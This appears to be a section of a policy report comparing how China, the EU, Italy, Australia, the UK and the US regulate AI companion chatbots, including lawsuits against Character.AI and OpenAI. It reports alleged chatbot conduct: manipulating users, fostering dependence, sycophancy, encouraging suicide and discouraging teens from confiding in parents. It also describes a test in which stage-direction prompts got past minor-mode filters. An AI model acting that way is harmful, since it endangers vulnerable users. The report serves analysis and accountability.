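Other duties concern product design. An operator may not flatter or indulge users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. It may not manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, or make replacing social contact a goal of the service. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. Some US laws address such tactics only for minors. Just Security found no US statute with a comparable ban on inducing dependence in adults.

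The same article of the measures also bans content that endangers national security or conflicts with "socialist core values". Operators therefore have to monitor intimate conversations for political speech as well as signs of distress, which is a good reason for other countries not to copy the measures in full.

The ban on inducing dependence is also hard to apply. Zhang Linghan, a law professor quoted in *拟人化互动服务之变* (冯, 2026), said there is no measurable standard for what counts as inducing addiction or for when a human must step in. For example, a companion that asks about a user's bad day the next evening could be comforting the user or building a habit, and the text gives the operator no way to tell which.

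### When a user is in distress

The measures require chatbots to try to calm users who show extreme emotions and encourage them to seek help. If a user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, or faces a serious financial loss, the operator must step in to help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Operators must collect these contacts and users' ages at registration.

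This goes well beyond the crisis referral in California's SB 243, which doesn't require an operator to contact anyone. It also makes false alarms more harmful, and even an accurate detector produces many of them. The word "clearly" suggests a high threshold, but the measures don't specify one. Unlike Adam's Law, they make no exception for a user whose guardian is causing the distress.

Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) and the outlet's earlier coverage show how China's rules changed between the draft and the final version. Sixth Tone reported that the draft would have required operators to start "immediate human intervention" when a minor or an elderly user expressed suicidal intent. The final version requires intervention for users of any age but doesn't say that a person must carry it out. The regulator also dropped a proposed ban on simulating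 elderly users' relatives, so elderly users may still talk to AI versions of family members.

The measures identify vulnerable users mainly by age. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticize this as too crude and propose also considering mental state. Their criticism is reasonable because a depressed 30-year-old may need more protection than a contented 70-year-old. But operators would have to infer users' mental health from their conversations, and the measures already require them to do this a lot.

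### Minors and data

Operators may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner, a virtual relative or any similar intimate relationship. Operators need a parent's consent to provide any other human-like service to children under 14. They must take effective steps to identify minors and move them to a "minor mode" with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of use, block particular characters and limit spending.

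New York and California restrict romantic or personal claims by chatbots, but neither names the family roles that China bans. China's ban makes sense if the concern is that a child will confide in the chatbot instead of a real family, even though a chatbot that plays an older brother may seem harmless next to one that plays a boyfriend. The ban will also prohibit a lot of innocent make-believe.

Users of all ages may copy and delete their chat histories. An operator needs the user's clear consent to give conversations to a third party, and separate consent to train a model on conversations that contain sensitive personal information, unless the law provides otherwise. The separate consent rule doesn't cover ordinary remarks, although a year of them can reveal as much about a user as a diagnosis would.

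### Safety assessments and small fines

An operator must assess its service's safety and file a report with the provincial regulator when it launches the service, adds related features or makes a major technical change. It must also do so once it has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check these assessments and may not list an app that breaks the rules. Operators separately file details of their algorithms under older regulations.

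The assessment covers areas including training data, crisis response, time spent, users' ages and complaints. Just Security points out that the assessment doesn't score emotional dependence as a separate category. An operator could therefore report average session length and the number of pop-ups without showing whether users were becoming more dependent.

If no other law sets a penalty, regulators first warn the operator and order it to correct the problem. An operator that refuses or commits a serious violation faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or about $1,500 to $15,000 by Latham & Watkins' conversion. The maximum doubles if the violation harms someone's life or health. These fines are trivial for ByteDance or Alibaba, so regulators' power to suspend a service or keep it out of app stores matters more.

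### The platforms close their agents

The companies behind China's largest chatbot apps responded by removing "agents", which are chatbots with a chosen name, personality and manner of speaking. Tencent closed the agent feature in Yuanbao on 30 June. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba announced in early July that they would close theirs in Doubao and Qwen. Both features were offline by the end of 15 July. The main assistants kept running. According to Just Security, Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Qwen had about 166 million, though only some of them used agents.

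The measures didn't require this. They allow companionship for adults and don't cover agents that only do tasks, yet the companies removed tutors and research helpers along with the virtual partners. Doubao attributed its decision to "product function adjustments". Zhang says the companies did it because users had made too many agents for the platforms to check one by one, and because a work agent could start acting as a companion without the platform noticing.

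Low revenue probably mattered too. 虎嗅's *AI伴侣监管新规生效* (2026) argues that the platforms saw little reason to pay for compliance on a feature that earned them so little money. It estimates that Maoxiang, ByteDance's separate companion app, brought in only about $2.27 million in the year to May 2026. Both explanations fit the evidence. A company with many paying users might have tried harder to keep the feature.

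Users had less than two weeks' notice of the closures. Some had modelled their agents on dead relatives, and others had talked to the same virtual partner daily for two years. Doubao gave its users until 15 October to save or move their data and directed them to Maoxiang. Qwen's users lost access to their previous conversations. The measures require operators to announce a closure in advance but set no minimum notice period, and users' right to copy their chat histories took effect only on the day Qwen finished closing its agents. Regulators who worry about dependence should also plan for dependent users losing the product, which China's regulators barely did.

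Many users moved to other apps. 北京日报's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026) found them discussing how to transfer an agent's personality to apps such as Maoxiang and Xingye, while smaller companies advertised to them. After just over ten messages with a character on Xingye, a reporter was offered a file of new "secrets" for the equivalent of 4 yuan. The closures may therefore have pushed the most attached users from general assistants toward apps that make money directly from emotional attachment.

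### Whether the rules for minors work

On the eve of the measures, 何 (2026), in *AI拟人化新规前夜，实测十款应用未成年人模式，仍默许亲密交互*, described a newspaper's test of ten companion apps. All ten had a minor mode, but only two could verify that a user was a minor, and none fully blocked intimate role-play. Several characters refused to become the tester's boyfriend, then agreed after the tester typed a stage direction describing how time had passed and the two had grown fond of each other. The filters evaluated each request separately and did not track how the relationship was developing, which is a serious fault in a companion app.

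Some apps tightened their rules when the measures took effect. 北京日报's *“AI陪伴”新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧* (2026) reports that EVE and MoMood required adults to verify their identity. Maoxiang and Zhumengdao added the two-hour reminder, and Zhumengdao also limited minors to 40 minutes a day. But new users of Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and Xingye could start chatting without an immediate identity check. When a reporter told a Maoxiang character that she was 13, the app showed a warning, but she could close it and continue.

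A month later, 新京报's *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026) described a student in her last year of middle school who held four accounts on one companion app, three of them registered as adult accounts. Those three mostly offered her romances and set no time limit. Although China has a national identity system, which US states lack, teenagers can still borrow a parent's number. Journalists tested only a few apps, so their results show that it isn't difficult for minors to get past the age checks, but not how many do.

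### Penalties so far

Chinese regulators acted against companion apps before July. The Shanghai regulator summoned Zhumengdao in June 2025 over suggestive content that harmed minors. In May 2026, a district regulator in Hangzhou had another app, EchoMe, removed from app stores after newspaper reporters found sexualized characters and a youth mode that users could skip.

The clearest official account since the measures took effect is 中国网信网's notice of 2 September, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). It partly names four platforms whose agents produced pornographic material and other content harmful to minors. It lists warnings, fines, removal and closure for platforms that refused to correct this, but doesn't specify which platform received which. It also reports action against more than 2,400 websites and apps, but that total covers every kind of AI misuse in the campaign, including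 fake news and impersonation. The notice doesn't cite the new measures, and none of its examples involves an operator that made an adult dependent.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU has no statute specifically for companion chatbots. Three parts of its AI Act could apply to them.

**Transparency.** Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. They must be told by the first interaction, and the act sets no interval for reminders. As in California, the maker of an app advertised as an AI girlfriend can argue that the exception for obvious cases applies.

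**Harmful manipulation.** Since February 2025, the act has banned AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. For a large company, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

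These bans protect adults and carry a maximum fine thousands of times China's, but they are harder to breach. If a companion begs a lonely man not to log off and he stays up another hour, a regulator could probably call this manipulative. It would still have to show that the technique impaired his ability to make an informed decision and that significant harm was likely. One lost hour isn't significant harm, though a year of such evenings might be. Loneliness isn't on the list of vulnerabilities, so a regulator would have to argue that it is a "social situation".

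**High-risk status.** The act requires risk management, documentation and human oversight for uses that it lists as high-risk, such as hiring and policing. Companionship isn't on the list, but some companion apps might still be covered because the list includes emotion recognition, which the act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. An app that detects sadness in a user's voice might therefore qualify, while one that detects it in typed words would not, although both could do the same harm. A therapy chatbot could also be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

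The European Commission can add new uses to the list of high-risk uses only within fields the list already contains, so adding companionship as a new field would take legislation. Supporters of that change can point out that the present rules mostly apply after harm has occurred, while high-risk status would require testing before release. But a broad category would impose the same paperwork on every general-purpose chatbot, a problem US legislators also faced with their definitions. The change also would not help soon, because under a deal EU negotiators reached in May 2026, the high-risk duties start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

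The European Parliament has favored limiting access instead. In a nonbinding resolution in November 2025, it called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, though those aged 13 to 15 could have access with parental consent.

### Italy's fine on Replika

European data protection law applied to companion apps before the AI Act did. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025, the authority fined Luka €5 million.

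The authority found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that the company had no way to check users' ages, although it claimed to exclude minors. Luka later added age checks, but the authority considered them deficient too. It also opened a second investigation, into how the company trained its model.

The fine is more than 150 times the maximum under China's measures. Because the authority used data law, it didn't have to prove that Replika had made anyone dependent. But a company could fix its privacy policy, legal basis and age checks and still offer adults the same companion.

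Italy has since passed a national AI law that requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI. British Columbia has instead sued OpenAI (see "Who enforces the laws, and what has been enforced").

### Australia and the UK

Australia's industry codes on age-restricted material have applied to AI companion chatbots since 9 March 2026. Industry groups drafted the codes, and the online safety regulator, eSafety, registered them, which makes them enforceable, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Operators must keep children away from sexual content and from material that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and must check users' ages if a chatbot can produce the restricted content.

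In October 2025, before these codes took effect, eSafety sent legal notices requiring the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to explain how they were protecting children under Australia's existing safety expectations. The notices were not findings that the companies had broken the law.

The UK's Online Safety Act was written for social media and search engines, so whether it applies to a chatbot depends on how the product works. Ofcom, the regulator, treats services where users share chatbots they have made, such as Character.AI, much like social networks. A chatbot that searches several websites may count as a search service, and one that can produce pornography needs strong age checks. But the act doesn't cover a companion that talks to only one user, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography, regardless of the user's age or how long they use it.

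In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi, which operates a companion service, over its age checks for pornography. The following month the UK government promised to bring all chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. That would close part of the gap in the act's coverage, but those duties would not apply to a companion that encourages a child to withdraw from friends without producing illegal content.

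### Dependence, manipulation and content

The rules reflect different ideas of how these products do harm, as the table shows.

| Jurisdiction | Main harm addressed | Does this protection cover adults? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Emotional dependence | Yes | Yes |
| EU (AI Act) | Deception and harmful manipulation | Yes | Yes, except high-risk duties |
| Italy (data protection) | Misuse of personal data, and children's access | Yes, for data | Yes |
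| Australia | Children's exposure to harmful content | No | Yes |
| UK | Illegal content, and children's exposure to harmful content | Yes, for illegal content | Yes, for some chatbots |

Of the measures in the table, only China's clearly address the case of a 40-year-old who gradually stops seeing friends because an AI companion is easier company. This assumes the companion never deceives him, produces illegal content or misuses his data. If the user were 13 and the conversation sexual, Chinese and Australian law would both apply, and British law might.

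China's theory is the broadest, but the evidence for it is thin. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they "only wanted to chat with AI". The survey doesn't establish whether chatbots made children withdrawn or withdrawn children preferred chatbots. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026) mentions a two-year Finnish study of nearly 2,000 chatbot users, which found that companions could ease loneliness but linked long-term use to more anxiety and depression. Long-term use could have caused the anxiety and depression or resulted from them.

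Content rules are much easier to enforce than rules on dependence. An official can open an app, claim to be 13 and record the chatbot's replies. To show dependence, the official would need months of one person's conversations, which the operator holds, and some idea of how that person would have lived without the chatbot. This may be why the Chinese regulator's September notice lists pornographic agents, which were illegal long before the new measures.

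## Congress, preemption and free speech

Congress can pass a federal law that overrides state chatbot laws, which is called preemption. Courts can strike down a state law, most likely under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The president can't repeal a state law, but the administration can sue a state or withhold some of its federal funding. As of December 2026, none of the federal bills described below has become law, so the state laws take effect on their own schedules.

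### Bills in Congress

| Bill | What it would do | Status in December 2026 | Likely effect on state companion laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Ban AI companions for minors | Not law; introduced October 2025 | Little left for state rules on minors' companion apps to do |
| SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) | Require risk assessments, audits and limits on chatbots for children | Not law; sent to a Senate committee in June 2026 | Depends on the final text |
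| CHAT Act 2.0 (Kim–Husted) | Set separate rules for companion, health and educational chatbots | Not law; introduced July 2026 | Depends on the final text |
| KIDS Act | Require an AI disclosure, among other online safety rules | Passed the House in June 2026; not law | Meant to let states go further, but disputed |
| Kids Online Safety Act and three other Senate bills | Regulate addictive design and AI chatbots | A committee approved them in August 2026; not law | Still under negotiation |

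Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18 and require them to check the age of every chatbot user. An operator could obey both this ban and the state laws by keeping minors off its companion app, so the state laws would probably survive unless the final text expressly preempted them. The ban covers chatbots designed to simulate friendship or emotional interaction. Like other tests based on a chatbot's purpose, this one could miss general-purpose chatbots, so a teenager who confided in one might still depend on state law.

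The SAFE KIDS Act, from Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would let children use chatbots under close regulation. According to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026), it would require annual independent audits, ban all advertising to children, and make providers notify parents promptly when a child is at risk of imminent harm. California's Adam's Law requires audits only every two years, permits some advertising, and lets operators offer a crisis line instead of alerting a parent. The SAFE KIDS Act's stricter rules would therefore help children even in California if they were a federal minimum. But if Congress made them the only standard, children might lose California's default limits on memory and session length.

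News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that the bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require age verification, break reminders and crisis referrals, and would bar AI from providing crisis counseling to minors. Congress would need to define "counseling" carefully, because a broad ban could stop a chatbot from asking a suicidal teenager why she won't call a hotline.

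The KIDS Act has come closest to becoming law, and it requires the least of chatbots. The House passed it by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). All twelve companion laws already require the AI disclosure it would mandate. Supporters describe it as a federal minimum that states may exceed, and its negotiators left out a clause preempting state AI laws. But a coalition of 44 state attorneys general warned that the bill could limit their power to enforce stronger protections.

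The warning is reasonable because one law can be stronger than another in some ways and weaker in others. If Congress required a notice at the start of every conversation, New York's 2025 law would be stronger because its notice recurs every three hours, but weaker because it requires the opening notice only once a day. A court would have to decide which parts of the state law remained in force.

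On 5 August a Senate committee advanced four bills, and several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act unanimously (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The act would require platforms to design their products with children's safety in mind, a duty the House left out. Many Republican senators and technology companies want federal law to preempt state AI laws, so negotiators could restore the preemption clause that the House omitted.

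*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate Senate draft from September that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care, and let the government block unsafe models. Its effect on companion laws would depend on the exceptions. A preemption clause covering every state law on AI would displace SB 243, but one limited to the safety of the most advanced models would not.

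The main argument for preemption is the cost of complying with many different laws. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warned of a patchwork that would complicate compliance while doing little to protect children. An operator can often avoid this problem by following the strictest rule everywhere, but one state's rule would then affect users in the others. New York, for example, bars chatbots from using much of what a minor told them earlier, so its rule would in effect decide whether a parent in California could turn memory on. That is a drawback, but replacing the state protections with a single federal notice would be worse.

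Any bill that Congress hasn't enacted when its session ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The state duties due to take effect on 1 January will therefore almost certainly do so before Congress can displace them.

### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over such laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a national standard that would preempt state laws, except those on child safety.

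That exception applies only to the proposal to Congress, so the order doesn't exempt child-safety laws from lawsuits or funding conditions. The exception also wouldn't cover rules that mainly protect adults, such as Illinois's ban on AI therapy or New York's requirement for a notice every three hours.

The task force also needs a legal basis for any suit, since an executive order can't preempt a state law by itself. One argument in the order is that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California pork law that applied equally to in-state and out-of-state producers. The companion laws also treat local and out-of-state companies alike.

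The order did not stop states from regulating AI. Six months later, Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that Illinois and other states were increasingly doing so. Ten of the twelve companion laws date from 2026.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute, limits state law by protecting online services from liability for content that someone else provided. Chatbot operators have trouble using this defense because their own models write the replies. The Daily Journal reports that it does not apply to AI companies in wrongful death cases, which is probably right, although the Supreme Court hasn't decided the question. Character.AI has a slightly better argument than most because users write many of its characters, but its model still writes what those characters tell people. Claims about a product's design may fall outside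 Section 230 entirely. Dobson Santiago's *The Listener's First Amendment* cites a 2022 ruling that Section 230 didn't protect Omegle from claims about its design. Omegle matched children with adult strangers at random, and the alleged fault was the matching, which took place before the users said anything to each other.

### Whether chatbot output is speech

The May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known ruling on whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output, but it left the question open. Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, argued that the First Amendment barred the whole lawsuit. Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of its customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" so early in the case that the chatbot's replies were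 speech.

Conway's main objection was that the defendants hadn't explained why the chatbot's output was speech. They compared the chatbot to video games and social media, which courts protect, but didn't show that it conveyed ideas in a similar way. Conway relied on a 2024 opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that the First Amendment might distinguish between an algorithm that carries out a person's choice to exclude a message and an AI tool that makes such choices itself. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the second.

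The judge also let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her rulings. In its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free speech group FIRE calls her First Amendment analysis "cursory". That criticism would carry more weight if she had ruled that the app's output was not speech.

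Other cases have left the question open too. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, also decided in May 2025, a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false story ChatGPT wrote about him. Dobson Santiago points out that the judge applied a First Amendment rule on fault, which treats the output much like a publisher's speech. In April 2026 a federal judge let a wrongful death suit against OpenAI go ahead, but Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes a ruling about parallel state cases, not speech. In a federal suit over a shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow argues that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

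### Whose speech it would be

A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so any free speech claim has to rest on the rights of a person or company. The digital rights group EFF argues that chatbot output can reflect the choices of both developers and users, and that users have a right to receive it. EFF warns that without this protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration. That risk is the best reason to expect that courts will eventually protect at least some output. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, also concludes that current doctrine protects AI-generated content, but considers this a sign that the doctrine has become detached from its democratic purpose.

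Dobson Santiago bases the free speech right on the listener alone. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, although it was doubtful that the foreign governments sending it had speech rights of their own. A chatbot's user could likewise have a right to read its replies even if nobody counts as the speaker.

That theory could protect almost any product that produces words, so Dobson Santiago would still let states regulate how a chatbot functions. Function is easy to separate from speech when the defect is a missing age check, but much harder when a companion is built to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate messages, because the defect is in the messages themselves. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that most injury claims, including negligence, would probably fail if courts gave chatbot output full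 protection as speech.

### How secure each duty is

If chatbot output is speech, a court must decide how strong a justification the state needs to regulate it. Laws that restrict speech because of its content usually face strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Few laws pass this test. Rules that don't depend on content generally face a looser test, intermediate scrutiny. States have the most freedom to make companies disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about their products. The table gives a rough forecast, assuming courts treat output as speech.

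| Duty | In force in December 2026? | How secure it looks |
|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | Yes, in New York, California and Hawaii | Very secure |
| Crisis referral | Yes, in the same three states | Fairly secure |
| Ban on claiming to be a licensed therapist | Yes, in Nevada and Tennessee, among others | Fairly secure, except for obvious fiction |
| Ban on AI therapy | Yes, in Illinois and four other states | Uncertain |
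| Default limits on memory and session length | No, from July 2027 in California | Uncertain |
| Age checks for companion features | No, from January 2027 in New York | Uncertain |
| Ban on giving minors opinions or flattery | No, from January 2027 in New York | Least secure |

**Notices.** Requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is AI is safe from free speech challenges because nobody disputes that a chatbot is a machine. Health warnings are more vulnerable. The technology trade group NetChoice sued New York on 13 November 2026 over a law requiring mental health warnings on social media. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes the law as forcing websites to speak for the state. A court has already blocked a similar law in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. These suits don't challenge companion laws, but SB 243 also makes operators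 disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. That warning would be easier to challenge than the AI disclosure because it is a judgment about risk.

**Crisis protocols.** A requirement to show users a crisis hotline number is fairly secure against a free speech challenge, because the number is factual and preventing suicide is plainly a compelling interest. A duty to prevent a chatbot from encouraging suicide is slightly less secure, because it restricts content. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld a criminal ban on assisting suicide but struck down the part that covered encouraging it. That case involved a human speaker, and a court might well allow stricter rules for a company's product, especially one that children use.

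**Feature bans.** New York's ban on personal opinions is the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it restricts replies for what they express, even when they are harmless. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed only a correlation with aggression. Much of the evidence on chatbot dependence also shows only correlation. Bans on sexual material are safer when they cover only what is legally obscene for minors. California's limits on memory and session length are more likely to survive than New York's ban because they apply whatever the chatbot says, though they still restrict how much a child can read.

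A successful challenge might not strike down all of New York's law. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court held that anyone challenging an entire law on free speech grounds must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. An operator might therefore have more success challenging only the ban on opinions than challenging it together with the ban on encouraging self-harm.

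States have long licensed therapists, which supports laws like Illinois's. But therapy consists mostly of talk, and in 2020 a federal appeals court treated it as speech in blocking two local bans on conversion therapy in Florida. A company could argue that Illinois's law bans speech, and the state could reply that the law regulates who may sell a health service.

Courts have become more willing to accept laws that require age checks. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Texas to require them for pornography sites, and in June 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Ohio's law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis accuse the judges in the Ohio case of ignoring evidence that social media's effects on children are mixed. The Texas case is an imperfect guide for chatbots because minors have no right to obscene material, whereas most companion chats are lawful for them to read.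 New York can respond that adults who refuse an age check can still use the chatbot and lose only certain features. Dickerson (2026) reports in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* that NetChoice is also challenging New York's SAFE for Kids Act, a social media law. If a court rejects that law's age checks, chatbot operators could use the ruling against the state's chatbot law.

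## Who enforces the laws, and what has been enforced

At least eleven US states have sued Character.AI or OpenAI over harm to users, and none of the eleven had a companion or AI therapy law in force when it sued. They have relied mainly on older consumer protection laws, which ban unfair or deceptive business practices. As of December 2026, the chatbot-specific penalties in New York's 2025 law, California's SB 243 and the main therapy laws are also available. Those in Oregon's and Washington's laws start on 1 January 2027.

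### Who can act, and for how much

| Law | Who can enforce it | Penalty or damages | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 (companions) | Attorney general only | Up to $15,000 per day | Yes |
| California, SB 243 (companions) | Injured users | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Yes |
| Oregon (companions) | Injured users | $1,000 per violation | No, from January 2027 |
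| Washington (companions) | Injured users and the attorney general | Consumer protection remedies | No, from January 2027 |
| Illinois (therapy) | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | Up to $10,000 per violation | Yes |
| Nevada (therapy) | The state | Up to $15,000 per violation | Yes |
| Tennessee (therapy claims) | The state and injured users | $5,000 per violation | Yes |
| Utah (mental health chatbots) | Division of Consumer Protection | Up to $2,500 per violation | Yes |

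Users can't sue under New York's 2025 law. If a companion app never shows the required notice, they can complain to the attorney general, but the operator pays no penalty unless the attorney general acts. California lets users sue, but only if the violation injured them. That is hard to show for a missing notice or crisis referral, since it is unclear how much either one helps users.

California's attorney general can probably sue over violations of SB 243 too, because the state's unfair competition law lets the attorney general seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice.

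Earlier AI laws mostly left enforcement to attorneys general. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) predicts that the new private suits will increase operators' legal risk. Businesses generally dislike private suits because a fixed sum per violation can turn a small technical fault into a large class action. California's injury requirement removes much of that risk. The better argument for private suits is that no attorney general's office can check every companion app, and families often learn of a failure first.

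In Illinois, the agency that enforces the therapy law also licenses therapists. It has experience with people who practice without a license, but testing a language model is a different job, so the agency may depend on complaints from users.

### What counts as one violation

Suppose a companion app's crisis protocol stops working for 30 days. During that time, 200 users each express suicidal thoughts on five different days, so the app misses 1,000 referrals. The table shows what the operator could owe in New York and California, depending on what a court counts as a violation.

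| State and unit | Violations | Total |
|---|---|---|
| New York, each day | 30 | Up to $450,000 |
| California, each injured user | 200 | $200,000 |
| California, each missed referral | 1,000 | $1,000,000 |

The California totals assume that all 200 users sue, that each can show an injury, and that none has losses above the minimum. SB 243 sets the minimum "per violation" but doesn't define what counts as one violation, so one court could award five times as much as another for the same fault.

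If the fault affected 20,000 users instead of 200, total penalties in California would be a hundred times higher, while New York's would stay the same if a court counted only days. A per-day penalty therefore burdens small operators more than large ones. A full year of violations in New York would cost at most about $5.5 million, which is roughly what Character.AI earned in its best month but very little for OpenAI. A court order to change the product would matter more to a company of OpenAI's size than the fine.

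### Why states use older law

Consumer protection law has practical advantages for a state. It already applied when the conduct in these cases took place, and the state doesn't have to show that ChatGPT counts as a companion, which is uncertain under several of the new statutes.

Consumer protection law also gives a state two kinds of claim. In a deception claim, the state argues that the company misled customers, for example by calling a product safe for children when it wasn't. In an unfairness claim, it argues that the product causes serious harm that customers can't reasonably avoid. Deception claims are less vulnerable to a free speech defense, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. Unfairness claims often concern the chatbot's replies, which courts may yet treat as speech.

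The drawback is vagueness, since a company can't easily tell whether a court will find its chatbot unfair. The companion laws give operators clearer duties, such as displaying a notice every three hours, and give states violations that are easier to prove.

### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, in a complaint dated 8 January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), the state alleges that the company promoted its app as safe for young users, although minors encountered manipulation, sexual content and material about self-harm there. It also accuses the company of collecting data from children without asking their parents. The complaint has five counts and seeks $2,000 for each willful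 violation.

Much of Kentucky's complaint concerns who the product was for. The state cites characters modelled on *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street* as evidence that the platform was built to entice children. This is a sensible argument because the more clearly a product appeals to children, the more misleading a false promise of safety becomes. The company could reply that characters written by users show what users wanted, not what the company intended.

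Kentucky also alleges that some characters called themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors and gave minors mental health advice. Bot Mutiny reports no ruling on Kentucky's claims. Pennsylvania's separate suit over false credentials relies on that state's licensing law (see "Restricting AI therapy").

The decision to sue the founders personally looks prudent now that Character Technologies has filed for bankruptcy. A bankruptcy filing pauses most lawsuits against the company that files, but it doesn't automatically protect the founders. A state can still enforce its consumer protection law against the company during the pause, but it can't collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy.

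### The government suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They accuse the company of violating state consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The states seek financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

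The states' central allegation is that OpenAI made ChatGPT sycophantic to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). Iowa also alleges that ChatGPT coached people to die by suicide. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities.

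OpenAI replies that it has built protections for teenagers, including parental controls and break reminders. It also says that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. These figures could both be accurate and the allegations still true. If 98 teenagers spend ten minutes a day on ChatGPT and two spend four hours, the average is still under 15 minutes, and the states are concerned about teenagers like those two. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework can also confide in it, as Adam Raine's parents say he did.

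OpenAI is more persuasive when it asks for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry". A court order against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI, and users who found ChatGPT too restrictive could switch to a competitor. In Liao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 behaved far less harmfully than Grok or the companion apps. States have reason to start with the most popular chatbot, but suing one company at a time won't necessarily reach the most harmful products.

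Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have AI companion laws that take effect in 2027. Idaho's may not cover ChatGPT, so the state's attorney general may continue to rely on the older law after the new one takes effect.

Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. The 2023 litigation against Meta involved far more attorneys general, 42, and shows what these suits could achieve. Levy reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. But the case took almost three years, long enough for some teenagers to become adults before it was settled.

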